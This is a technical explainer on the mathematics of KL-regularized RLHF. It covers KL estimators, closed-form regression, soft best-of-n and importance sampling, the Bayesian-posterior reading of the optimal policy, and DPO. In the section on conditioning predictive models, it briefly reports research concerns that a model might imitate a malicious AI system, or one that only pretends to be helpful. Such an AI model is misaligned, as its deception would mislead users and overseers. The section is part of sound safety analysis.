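Most trainers never compute soft values directly. They sample responses from the current policy and adjust the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely, using the gradient of J:

∇J = E_π[ ( r − β log(π/π_ref) − b ) · ∇ log π ]

Here b is any number that doesn't depend on the response. It leaves the average unchanged, since ∇ log π averages to zero under π, but a good choice of b reduces the noise. At the optimum, every response has the same penalized reward, r − β log(π*/π_ref) = β log Z, so setting b = β log Z makes each sample's contribution zero.

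PPO requires a reward at each token. According to Zhong and colleagues, open-source implementations deduct β log(π/π_ref) at every token and add the reward model's score only at the last one. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the remaining penalized reward from each point in the response. For the optimal policy, that prediction would be V*.

Because the whole score arrives at the end, the critic has to estimate how much each token contributed to it. For the optimal policy, the token-level formula gives this contribution as β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], the change in soft value that the token causes. In the example, writing B raises the soft value from 1.03 to 1.07, and writing the good continuation raises it from 1.07 to 3. Zhong and colleagues use this change as a reward for each token. Since π* is unknown, they replace it with a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization,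 which learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

In their experiments with Llama-3-8B, this version of PPO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions, compared with 19.5% for standard PPO. The two runs also used different reward signals, since the new method combined the substitute for π* with a small reward model and standard PPO used only a large one. Zhong and colleagues also argue theoretically that token-level rewards can exponentially reduce the number of responses a learner must try to find the best one. However, their proof takes the token rewards to be the log-probabilities of an already strong model, so the learner receives much of the solution in advance.

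Policy gradients have the correct target, but training rarely reaches it exactly because the critic is imperfect and clipping alters the gradient. A later section on the reward-KL frontier covers measured distances from the optimum.

### Estimating the KL term

A trainer also has to estimate the divergence from samples. Let w = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) for a response y sampled from π. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators, k₁, k₂ and k₃, on two pairs of normal distributions with variance 1. The means are 0.1 apart in the first pair, where the true KL is 0.005, and 1 apart in the second, where it is 0.5. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

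| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = −log w | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k₂ = ½ (log w)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k₃ = w − 1 − log w | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

On this evidence k₃ is the best choice. It adds w − 1 to k₁, which cancels much of the noise without changing the average, because w averages to 1 under π. It is also never negative, whereas k₁ is negative for many samples.

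Schulman's comparison concerns the value of the KL divergence, but training depends on its gradient. An unbiased estimate of the value can have the wrong gradient, and the error depends on whether the trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number or puts it in the loss function and differentiates it.

- **k₁.** Subtracting k₁ from the reward gives exactly the gradient above. In the loss, its gradient is ∇ log π, which averages to zero, so *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) concludes that this amounts to no penalty at all and can add noise.
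- **k₂.** In the loss, the gradient of k₂ is log(π/π_ref) · ∇ log π, which is the correct gradient of the KL term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves this for samples from the current policy. Once the trainer takes several steps on the same batch, as in PPO, the estimate is biased.
- **k₃.** *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that k₃ gives a biased gradient in either place.

The bias of k₃ can be substantial. When k₃ is used in the loss, its gradient is (1 − w) · ∇ log π. For one-token responses, this averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has a different optimum, as the last section showed. For longer responses, *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that the gradient still resembles that of the reversed divergence at each token, with contexts sampled from π.

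Subtracting βk₃ from the reward can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy gives a response a tenth of its reference probability, so w = 10. Subtracting βk₁, with k₁ = −2.3, adds 2.3β to the response's reward and raises its probability back toward the reference, whereas subtracting βk₃, with k₃ = 6.7, takes away 6.7β and lowers its probability further.

This matters in practice because DeepSeek's GRPO adopted k₃, as the blog post *kl grad* notes. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* recommends combining the value of k₃ with the gradient of k₂. A trainer can also reduce noise in the value by computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, instead of estimating it from the sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes an estimator of this kind, called Rao-Blackwellized.

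### Regression on the closed form

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives an equation that holds for every response:

β log[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] = r(x,y) − V*(x)

A trainer can therefore fit the policy by least squares, adjusting the weights until the left side matches the right on sampled responses. The only unknown, V*(x), depends on an average over the reference policy, so the trainer can estimate it before training begins. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* for mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and 0. They sample eight answers per problem from the reference policy and compute V̂(x), which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over those answers. Training then needs only one new answer per problem and no critic.

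V̂ is too low on average because the expected logarithm of a noisy average is below the logarithm of the true average. If the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time and β = 0.5, the soft value is 0.14, but there is a 66% chance that all eight answers are wrong and V̂ is 0. No policy can then satisfy the equation exactly, because the probabilities it requires add up to 1.32. Using the average reward in place of the soft value is simpler still, but the error is larger when β is small compared with the spread of rewards. In the two-token example, the average after B is 0.3 and the soft value is 1.07.

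These errors in V̂ add only noise to the gradient at the start of an update, when the samples come from the current policy. The gradient of the squared error is then −2β times the gradient of J, whatever the value of V̂, because V̂ plays the same role as b in the policy gradient. The errors cause bias only as the policy moves away from the one that produced the batch. This probably explains why Brantley and colleagues could use a coefficient of 0.5 to compute V̂ and 0.001 in the regression, although the equation requires the same β in both places.

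On competition mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% on MATH500 after 11 hours of training, while PPO and GRPO took about 20 hours and scored 74.4% and 73.2%. It also diverged least from the reference policy, at 0.078 compared with 0.133 and 0.172. The three methods scored about the same with 1.5-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, so only the advantages in speed and divergence were consistent across model sizes. Using more initial answers per problem improved results, up to about eight. Skipping the problems on which all eight answers were wrong cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy.

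Brantley and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the expected reward of π* without special exploration. The proof assumes that the trained model can represent π* and that the reference policy solves every problem with at least some fixed probability. Part of their error bound grows as 1/√β, so the bound is weak at the coefficient of 0.001 they used in the regression.

### Resampling from the reference policy

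Another option is to leave the model unchanged and reweight its samples. If the highest possible reward, r_max, is known, rejection sampling produces exact draws from π*. It draws a response from the reference policy, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and otherwise tries again. This doesn't require Z, but it takes exp((r_max − V*(x))/β) attempts on average, which is 7.1 in the two-token example and can be enormous elsewhere.

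Soft best-of-n fixes the number of attempts instead. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces the method as a generalization of ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the highest-scoring response and is the limit as β approaches zero. As n grows at a fixed β, the output distribution π_n approaches π*, with an error of at most

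KL(π* ‖ π_n) ≤ log( 1 + C/n )

where C is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference policy divided by the square of its average. In the two-token example C is 2.07, so the bound is 0.23 nats for 8 draws and 0.02 for 100.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), which is 0.27 at β = 1, 13 at β = 0.25 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats then requires roughly 27, 1,300 and 550,000 draws, respectively. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also proves that, in general, the error can't shrink faster than 1/n.

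With too few draws, soft best-of-n stays too close to the reference policy. It can only select a response that was drawn, so it can't multiply any response's probability by more than n. In the example, π* makes the response worth 3 about 7.1 times as likely as the reference policy does. With two draws, soft best-of-n gives that response a probability of 0.09, whereas π* gives it 0.36.

### How many samples resampling needs

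The number of draws needed depends mainly on KL(π* ‖ π_ref). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution sampled. One of their theorems covers the case in which Z is unknown and the weights are divided by their own sum. Soft best-of-n is an instance of this case, because the probability that it returns a response from a given set equals the average value of this estimate of the set's probability under π*.

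A typical response from π* has a log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) close to its average under π*, which is the KL divergence. The reference policy therefore produces such a response about exp(KL) times less often than π* does. Together, the typical responses have a probability of about 1 under π* and so about exp(−KL) under the reference. Someone who draws far fewer than exp(KL) samples from the reference will probably see none of them, and will spread all the weight over responses that π* rarely gives.

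The trainer can't detect the failure from the samples. Suppose the divergence is 20 nats and the trainer draws exp(12) ≈ 163,000 responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem implies that, with at least 98% probability, the reweighted sample contains no response with a log-ratio above 16, even if π* gives such responses nearly all the time. They also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled weights, since the sample is missing the rare large weights that would raise the variance.

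At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, the rule gives about 22,000 samples per prompt, and each further nat multiplies the number by e. The divergence tends to grow with response length. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent choices between A and B, which are equally likely under the reference, and each A adds 1 to the reward. At β = 1, π* picks A with probability 0.73 each time. The divergence is 0.11 nats per choice and 11.1 nats in total, so the rule gives about 66,000 samples. The log-ratio has a standard deviation of 4.4 nats, so this figure is rough, and a trainer might need far more.

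The error bound for soft best-of-n requires more draws because it depends on the variance of the weights. In the same example, C is 0.21 for one choice and about 250 million for 100 choices, so with 100 choices the bound becomes useful only beyond about 250 million draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) is always at most C + 1 and that the gap can be arbitrarily large, since rare, very large weights dominate the variance but affect an average of logarithms much less. When the log-ratio varies widely, though, the Chatterjee-Diaconis bounds also leave a gap between the necessary and sufficient numbers of draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a single necessary and sufficient condition for estimating rare events.

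Resampling needs far fewer samples when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At small β, π* is close to the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference is correct with probability p, the restricted policy has a divergence of −log p, and the sample-size rule gives 1/p, the average number of attempts needed to get one success. A problem solved 5% of the time therefore needs about 20 samples, and one solved 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000, regardless of response length.

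In the example of 100 independent choices, one could instead draw and reweight each choice separately, which would take a few dozen draws per choice. In the analysis of soft best-of-n, the same comparison shows that the number of draws needed to sample whole blocks grows exponentially with their length. Reweighting each part separately requires a score for each part, and it reproduces π* here only because the choices are independent and their rewards add up. In ordinary text, the score would have to be the soft value. Brantley and colleagues describe an earlier method, Q#, that learns a network for Q* and uses it to guide the reference model's generation token by token. This avoids the exponential number of samples but depends on the network's accuracy.

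Training can reach distant policies because the trainer samples from the new policy after each update, so the sample-size rule applies to the distance between successive policies. If the trainer covers the 11.1 nats of the example by raising 1/β from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, each new policy is only 0.10 to 0.13 nats from the previous one. A few samples per step are then enough to see responses typical of the next policy. However, the model must learn each intermediate policy accurately, and Song and Zhu's runs fell well short of that.

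## The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) and renormalizes to get the posterior. In π*, the hypotheses are the possible responses, π_ref is the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood. Researchers agree on the algebra but disagree about what evidence the reward represents and whether the Bayesian reading should change how they think about training.

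### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A likelihood has to be the probability of some event. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, supplies one by adding a yes/no variable O, where O = 1 means that a choice is "optimal", and setting the probability of O = 1 to the exponential of the reward. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this works only if rewards are never positive. Subtracting the highest possible reward, r_max, makes it work for any reward with an upper limit:

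P(O = 1 | x, y) = exp( [ r(x,y) − r_max ]/β )

The best possible response counts as optimal with probability 1, and a response whose reward is lower by β counts as optimal with probability 0.37. The subtraction doesn't change the posterior, which is π*:

P(y | x, O = 1) = π_ref(y|x) · P(O = 1 | x, y) / P(O = 1 | x) = π*(y|x)

The denominator, called the evidence, is the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy counts as optimal. For responses A and B, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1, the likelihoods are 1 and 0.368. The evidence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.684, and the posterior probability of A is 0.5/0.684 = 0.73, as before.

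The token-level formula applies the same rule one token at a time. Up to a constant factor, exp(V*(s)/β) is the probability that the reference policy, continuing from s, ends with an optimal response. In the two-token example, r_max is 3, and this probability is 0.135 after A and 0.145 after B. A and B have equal prior probability, so the posterior probability of B is 0.145/(0.135 + 0.145) = 0.52.

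Scaling exp(r/β) to a probability requires rewards to have an upper limit. If the rewards of sampled responses follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, Z is finite and π* exists, but no constant scales exp(r/β) down to a probability for every response. Fan more cautiously calls π* a "Gibbs posterior" and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. A Gibbs posterior is a generalized Bayesian update in which an exponentiated score replaces the likelihood, and the score need not describe an event.

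In this interpretation, β sets the strength of the evidence. The likelihoods of independent observations multiply, so observing O = 1 ten times at β = 1 has the same effect as observing it once at β = 0.1. This also explains why T rounds of training with a moving reference equal a single round at β/T, since each round updates on O = 1 again as if it were a new independent observation.

### The evidence lower bound

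Posteriors are often too complicated to compute. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a more manageable family of distributions, where closeness means a small KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior. It finds that member by maximizing a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence, known as the evidence lower bound. Here the bound comes from the identity that proved the theorem:

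log P(O = 1 | x) = [ J(π) − r_max ]/β + KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right never exceeds the left side and equals it only at π*. J/β is therefore the evidence lower bound, up to a constant. For A and B at β = 1, the log evidence is −0.38. The reference policy has J = 0.50, which gives a bound of −0.50, and the gap of 0.12 is its divergence from π*. Maximizing J over the policies that a network can represent is variational inference, with those policies as the manageable family.

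### Korbak, Perez and Buckley's argument

Korbak and colleagues argue from this equivalence that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They start from the premise that maximizing reward alone leads to distribution collapse even when the reward is perfect, so the problem is the objective.

Korbak and colleagues' next premise is that the KL penalty changes the problem from maximizing a reward to matching a target distribution, the posterior. They conclude that the penalty has a principled origin and explains why fine-tuned models stay fluent and varied. The equivalence is exact, but it supports these conclusions less than it seems to. It holds at every positive β, and as β approaches zero, the posterior collapses onto the highest-scoring responses. Bayes' rule prescribes such a collapse when the evidence is overwhelming. In an ordinary Bayesian problem,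 a model of how the data arose determines the strength of the evidence, but here the trainer sets it by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers little guidance on such choices.

The paper then separates modeling, which is writing down the target distribution, from inference, which is producing samples from something close to it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to write a target. If a chatbot must never curse, the trainer can define b(y) as 1 for responses without curses and 0 for the rest, and use π_ref(y|x) · b(y), renormalized, as the target. (The paper's printed definition of b swaps the 0 and 1.) Curses then have zero probability, and all other responses keep their relative probabilities. For either target, the trainer can fine-tune the model or leave it unchanged and filter its samples.

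This separation is the most useful part of the argument because it distinguishes a target that doesn't express what people want from a trained model that is far from its target. When a bug flipped the sign of Ziegler and colleagues' reward, the target was wrong. Song and Zhu's models had a well-defined target but moved about a third of the way toward it.

Korbak and colleagues point to what they call a "double dissociation": reinforcement learning without a KL term degenerates, while some methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. They infer that RLHF succeeds because of distribution matching rather than reward maximization. The objective can still be written as reward maximization with the reward r − β log(π/π_ref), but they regard this as only a redescription because it gives no reason for choosing that reward.

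### Generative Distributional Control

Their main example of divergence minimization without reinforcement learning is Generative Distributional Control, which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, introduced. The method starts from requirements on the model's output as a whole. For instance, every text should be about sports, and half of the texts should mention a female character. Among all distributions that meet the requirements, Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. When the requirements are averages of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the solution is again a tilted reference:

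p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … )

The weighted sum of features replaces r/β. Here the trainer specifies the target averages of the features and computes the weights from them. If the original model mentions a female character in 20% of its texts and the goal is 50%, the odds must rise from 1/4 to 1, so λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In general, Khalifa and colleagues sample from the original model, reweight the samples, and adjust the feature weights until the reweighted averages match the targets. For requirements that every response must meet, the filter b replaces the exponential.

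This way of specifying a target can set how often a feature appears, which a bare reward can't. Rewarding each text that mentions a female character, with no KL penalty, leads to an optimum in which every text mentions one. A KL-regularized objective could reach exactly 50%, but only if the trainer happened to set r/β to 1.39 for this feature.

Khalifa and colleagues then train the model to minimize KL(p ‖ π), whereas maximizing J minimizes KL(π ‖ p). They draw samples from a proposal distribution, initially the original model, and raise each sample's log-probability with a weight proportional to p divided by the proposal. When the trained model is closer to p than the proposal is, it becomes the new proposal. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is not reinforcement learning, because the divergence is an average over responses from p instead of responses from the policy.

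Both directions of the KL divergence have the same optimum if the network can represent the target exactly, but otherwise their optima can differ greatly. Suppose the target gives the two-token responses AA and BB a probability of one half each, and the policy must choose its tokens independently. Minimizing KL(π ‖ p) then gives a policy with no variety, which always writes AA or always writes BB, because any other policy would sometimes write AB or BA, which have zero probability under the target. Minimizing KL(p ‖ π) gives a policy that chooses A or B with equal probability at each position, so it produces both valid responses but writes an invalid one half the time. Real language models condition each token on the earlier ones and can avoid this particular problem.

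In experiments with GPT-2, Khalifa and colleagues report that their method balanced meeting the requirements with staying near the original model better than strong baselines did. Korbak and colleagues describe the results of such methods as comparable with those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which supports their claim that reward maximization isn't necessary. Reward maximization may still help where trainers do use it, for example in working out which tokens earned a reward that arrives only at the end.

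### Objections to the argument

Some critics accept the mathematics but reject the goal of matching a posterior. They argue that the best action is usually not random, so a policy that always gives the output that looks best is often correct. For example, someone who wants the shortest path through a maze doesn't need a probability distribution over the ten shortest. When variety does matter, as with several attempts at one problem, these critics would build it into the reward by scoring each attempt on whether it succeeds where earlier ones failed.

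The reference policy can be a poor source of variety because π* keeps its proportions among equally good answers. If the reference uses one correct method 99% of the time, ten samples from π* have less than a 10% chance of including any other correct method.

The reply is that the prior contains information that the reward lacks. Nobody has a perfect reward model, and text from the web already reflects much of what people know and value. If that distribution needs only modest correction, the reward model has to be accurate only on text that resembles it, which is easier than judging arbitrary text. This is a good reason to keep the penalty, but it relies on the prior to protect against a wrong reward, whereas Korbak and colleagues hold that a policy that always gives a single answer would be undesirable even if the reward were right. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a language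 model is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

Another objection is that the exact penalty matters little while training changes the model only slightly. Any method that raises the reward and limits how fast the model changes should then work, and a well-tuned PPO run may need no penalty toward the reference. Defenders of the Bayesian view answer that clipping and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so a run that uses them still updates a prior. This is plausible for a run that stops early but not for a long one, because PPO limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the reference.

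### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Other researchers value the penalty because it could keep the fine-tuned model a conditional version of the original. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask how people could safely use a powerful language model if it is a predictor of the world and not an agent with goals. In their account, pretraining teaches the model to predict the output of a "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. A prompt conditions the model on an observation, and the model predicts what else the camera would record in worlds where that observation occurs. Their main concern is that the model might predict the output of a malicious AI system instead of a trustworthy person.

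A prompt can condition a model only on a particular sequence of tokens, while fine-tuning on a reward might impose an indirect condition, such as that the text meets certain criteria. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of the same work, Hubinger and colleagues discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" that RLHF produces a predictive model implementing some conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, say, an agent. They write that if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

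They also give reasons for doubt. Fine-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of answer and lose others that are equally good, which π* would not do. Training may also produce a conditional other than the intended one. For example, rewarding helpfulness could lead the model to predict either a very helpful AI or one that pretends to be helpful, since both earn high rewards. The theorem can't resolve these doubts because it gives the best probabilities for each prompt, given that prompt's rewards, whereas the hypothesis concerns how a trained network generalizes to prompts it never saw in training.

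When the reward is 1 for responses with some property and 0 for the rest, though, the optimal policy is exactly a conditional distribution. The likelihoods are then 1 and exp(−1/β). As β approaches zero, the second likelihood vanishes, and π* becomes the reference policy conditioned on the property, which is the same target that the filter b defines. At a positive β, the evidence is like the report of a witness who always reports the property when it is present and wrongly reports it with probability exp(−1/β) when it is absent. At β = 0.5, the witness is wrong about 14% of the responses without the property, which is why a reference policy that answers correctly 20% of the time reached only 65% in the earlier example.

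When people can only estimate whether a response has the property, *Interactions with other approaches* recommends using the logarithm of the estimated probability as the reward. At β = 1, π* is then the reference policy multiplied by that probability and renormalized, which is Bayes' rule for an uncertain judgment. If the estimates for two responses are 0.9 and 0.5, the update at β = 1 favors the first by a factor of 1.8. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, which is equivalent to updating on ten independent judgments with the same estimates.

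### What a learned reward is evidence of

The scores of a reward model trained on human comparisons estimate the odds that a labeler prefers one response to another. They are not log-likelihoods of this kind, because no labeler observes that a response is "optimal". We can, however, construct an event that fits. If a response competes against a far better rival, its probability of winning is nearly proportional to exp(r), so at β = 1 the update resembles learning that a labeler preferred the response to an almost unbeatable one. At β = 0.1, it resembles learning that ten labelers independently did so. Nobody ran these comparisons, so the "evidence" is a convention that the trainer adopts by choosing β.

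The posterior treats r(x,y) as exact, so it does not account for uncertainty about the reward. The standard Bayesian way to include that uncertainty is to average the weight exp(r(x,y)/β) over the possible rewards, but among responses with the same expected reward, this favors those whose reward is less certain. Suppose that one response is certainly worth 1, and that another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. At β = 1, the first has a weight of e = 2.72, while the second has an average weight of (1 + e²)/2 = 4.19. A trainer worried about errors in the reward would want to favor the first response, which is the effect of the conservative ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested.

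### Random environments

The same preference for uncertainty makes the optimal policy differ from the posterior when something other than the model controls part of what happens. In the earlier variant of the two-token problem, for example, a search tool determines what follows B. The best probability of B at β = 1 is then 0.33, because the model can't influence the tool.

Bayes' rule gives a different answer when it is applied to whole trajectories, which include both the model's choices and the tool's results. It multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(r), which gives B a probability of 0.52, the same as if the model controlled the continuation. But the tool still returns the result worth 3 only 10% of the time, so a model that chooses B with probability 0.52 reaches a J of 0.64, compared with 0.71 for the optimal policy and 0.65 for the unchanged reference policy.

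The error grows as β falls. At β = 0.25, the posterior chooses B more than 99% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.30, compared with 0.96 for the optimal policy. Levine traces the problem to how inference values an action with random consequences. This value is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so one very good outcome dominates even if bad ones are much more likely. He calls the resulting behavior "risk seeking". The posterior gives the probability that each action was taken, given a good outcome, and good outcomes depend partly on luck.

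Levine solves this with variational inference, holding the environment's probabilities fixed so that only the policy can change. The evidence lower bound is then still J/β, up to the constant, and the correct policy maximizes it, but the bound no longer reaches the log evidence. In the example, β log Z is 1.03 and the highest J is 0.71. The gap of 0.32 nats is the divergence between the trajectories that the best policy produces and those in the posterior. When the model writes all the text itself, each token determines the next state and the gap disappears. For a model that uses tools or talks with people, the optimal policy is only the best available approximation to the posterior.

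Inference can also mislead an agent that is still learning how its environment works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular version of reinforcement learning as inference can perform poorly even in very basic problems. An agent has to consider how its actions affect what it will later observe and learn. The paper also shows that a small modification to this approach yields algorithms that provably perform well.

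### Uses of the Bayesian reading in 2026

Fan uses the posterior to connect several training methods. One method samples responses from the reference policy and trains the model on them as ordinary examples, weighting each by exp(r/β). He shows that this minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), the same direction of KL that Generative Distributional Control minimizes. He also treats PPO-style training as an approximation to that minimization. However, maximizing J minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), and the two minimizations are guaranteed to give the same policy only if the network can represent π*.

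In Fan's experiments on Qwen3-4B, a PPO-style method and GRPO gave nearly identical updates when the sampled responses overlapped well with the target, and diverged when they didn't. Both methods learn from sampled responses by policy gradients, so their agreement is weak evidence of which divergence they minimize. The effect of overlap is more informative. If the reference rarely produces high-reward responses, a few samples receive almost all the weight and the updates become unstable. Fan uses this to explain why developers often train a model on good examples before reinforcement learning. In Bayesian terms, they replace the prior with one that makes the posterior easier to reach. If they then use the new model as the reference, the target changes too.

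Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply this Bayesian reading to models whose weights they can't access. They treat a commercial model as a fixed prior over an agent's trajectories in a simulated environment and try to sample from the posterior. Their program runs 15 trajectories in parallel. At certain steps, a separate network estimates how much reward each unfinished trajectory will earn, and the program tends to drop those with low estimates and copy those with high ones. It returns the trajectory with the highest reward. The table compares its scores with those of a single run and the best of 15 independent runs.

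| Environment | Model | Single run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
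| TextCraft (crafting items) | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single run comes from having 15 attempts. Guided selection usually adds a smaller gain, but it lowers GPT-5.1's score on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 was already so good at this task that the network had too little variety to learn from and discarded promising trajectories. They also compared the method with GRPO on SciWorld. When both started from Qwen-2.5-3B, the method overtook GRPO at 25 trajectories. With GPT-5.1 as the prior, 5 trajectories were enough to beat a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained with GRPO, but that comparison also reflects the difference between the two models.

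These scores support the search procedure more than the theory behind it. Hwang and colleagues train the network on the later rewards in single sampled runs, so it learns an average reward instead of the soft value needed to sample exactly from the posterior. They also report the best trajectory, while a sample from the posterior would sometimes be worse.

Their posterior includes the environment's responses, so when those responses are random, it is optimistic in the way Levine describes. This is harmless in a simulator, where the program can run many copies and keep a lucky one. But an agent that spends real money or sends real messages can't discard its unlucky runs, so for that agent the trajectory posterior overstates what any policy can achieve.

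## Direct Preference Optimization as an inversion of the formula

The formula for π* gives the optimal policy for a reward, and it can be inverted to compute the reward of every response from π* and the reference policy, up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses this inversion to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, provably has the same optimum as standard RLHF, but the proof relies on conditions that real training rarely meets in full.

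### From the formula to a loss

Standard RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then maximizes J with that reward. Fitting the reward requires an assumption about how labelers choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every response a score and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [ exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂)) ] = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which gives the earlier figures of 73% for a score difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2.

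Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[ π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ] )

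Only the two policies remain on the right side. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with a trainable policy π and look for the weights that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

averaged over the comparisons. Computing it takes only the probabilities that the two models give to the two recorded responses, so the trainer never has to sample from the policy.

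The three-response example, with rewards 0, 1 and 3, confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the logarithms of π*/π_ref are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13. The last two differ by 2, as do the rewards of the second and third responses. The chance that a labeler prefers the third response to the second is therefore σ(2) = 0.88. At β = 0.25, the log-ratios of these two responses differ by 8, and multiplying by β again gives the reward difference of 2.

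The data also determine the policy. Comparisons among the three responses determine the differences between their log-ratios, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 then determines the log-ratios themselves. With enough comparisons of every pair, π* is the only policy that minimizes the loss.

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−β · σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

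where r̂ = β log(π/π_ref). Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability that the current policy implies for the opposite choice. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when π equals π_ref. At π*, comparisons of the second and third responses have a weight of 0.12 in the 88% of cases where the third wins and 0.88 in the 12% where it loses. The two pushes cancel, and training stops. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight, which never reaches such a balance, could make the model degenerate.

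### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues call r̂ the implicit reward. For π*, r̂ equals the true reward minus β log Z(x), so in the example it is −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13 instead of 0, 1 and 3. This shift is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences that the Bradley-Terry model implies.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each family of rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant includes a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), namely the one whose partition function is 1. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a reward model can.

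The correspondence between rewards and optimal policies makes DPO equivalent to fitting a reward model and then finding its optimal policy, provided both procedures are carried out exactly on the same comparisons. For every reward, the DPO loss of its optimal policy equals the reward model's loss, so the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the comparisons. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that this holds even when the labelers' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a best-fitting reward exists. If no score describes what the labelers want, both methods therefore produce the same wrong policy.

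### Preferences without a score

Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so both RLHF and DPO return the reference policy and predict that labelers will split evenly on every pair.

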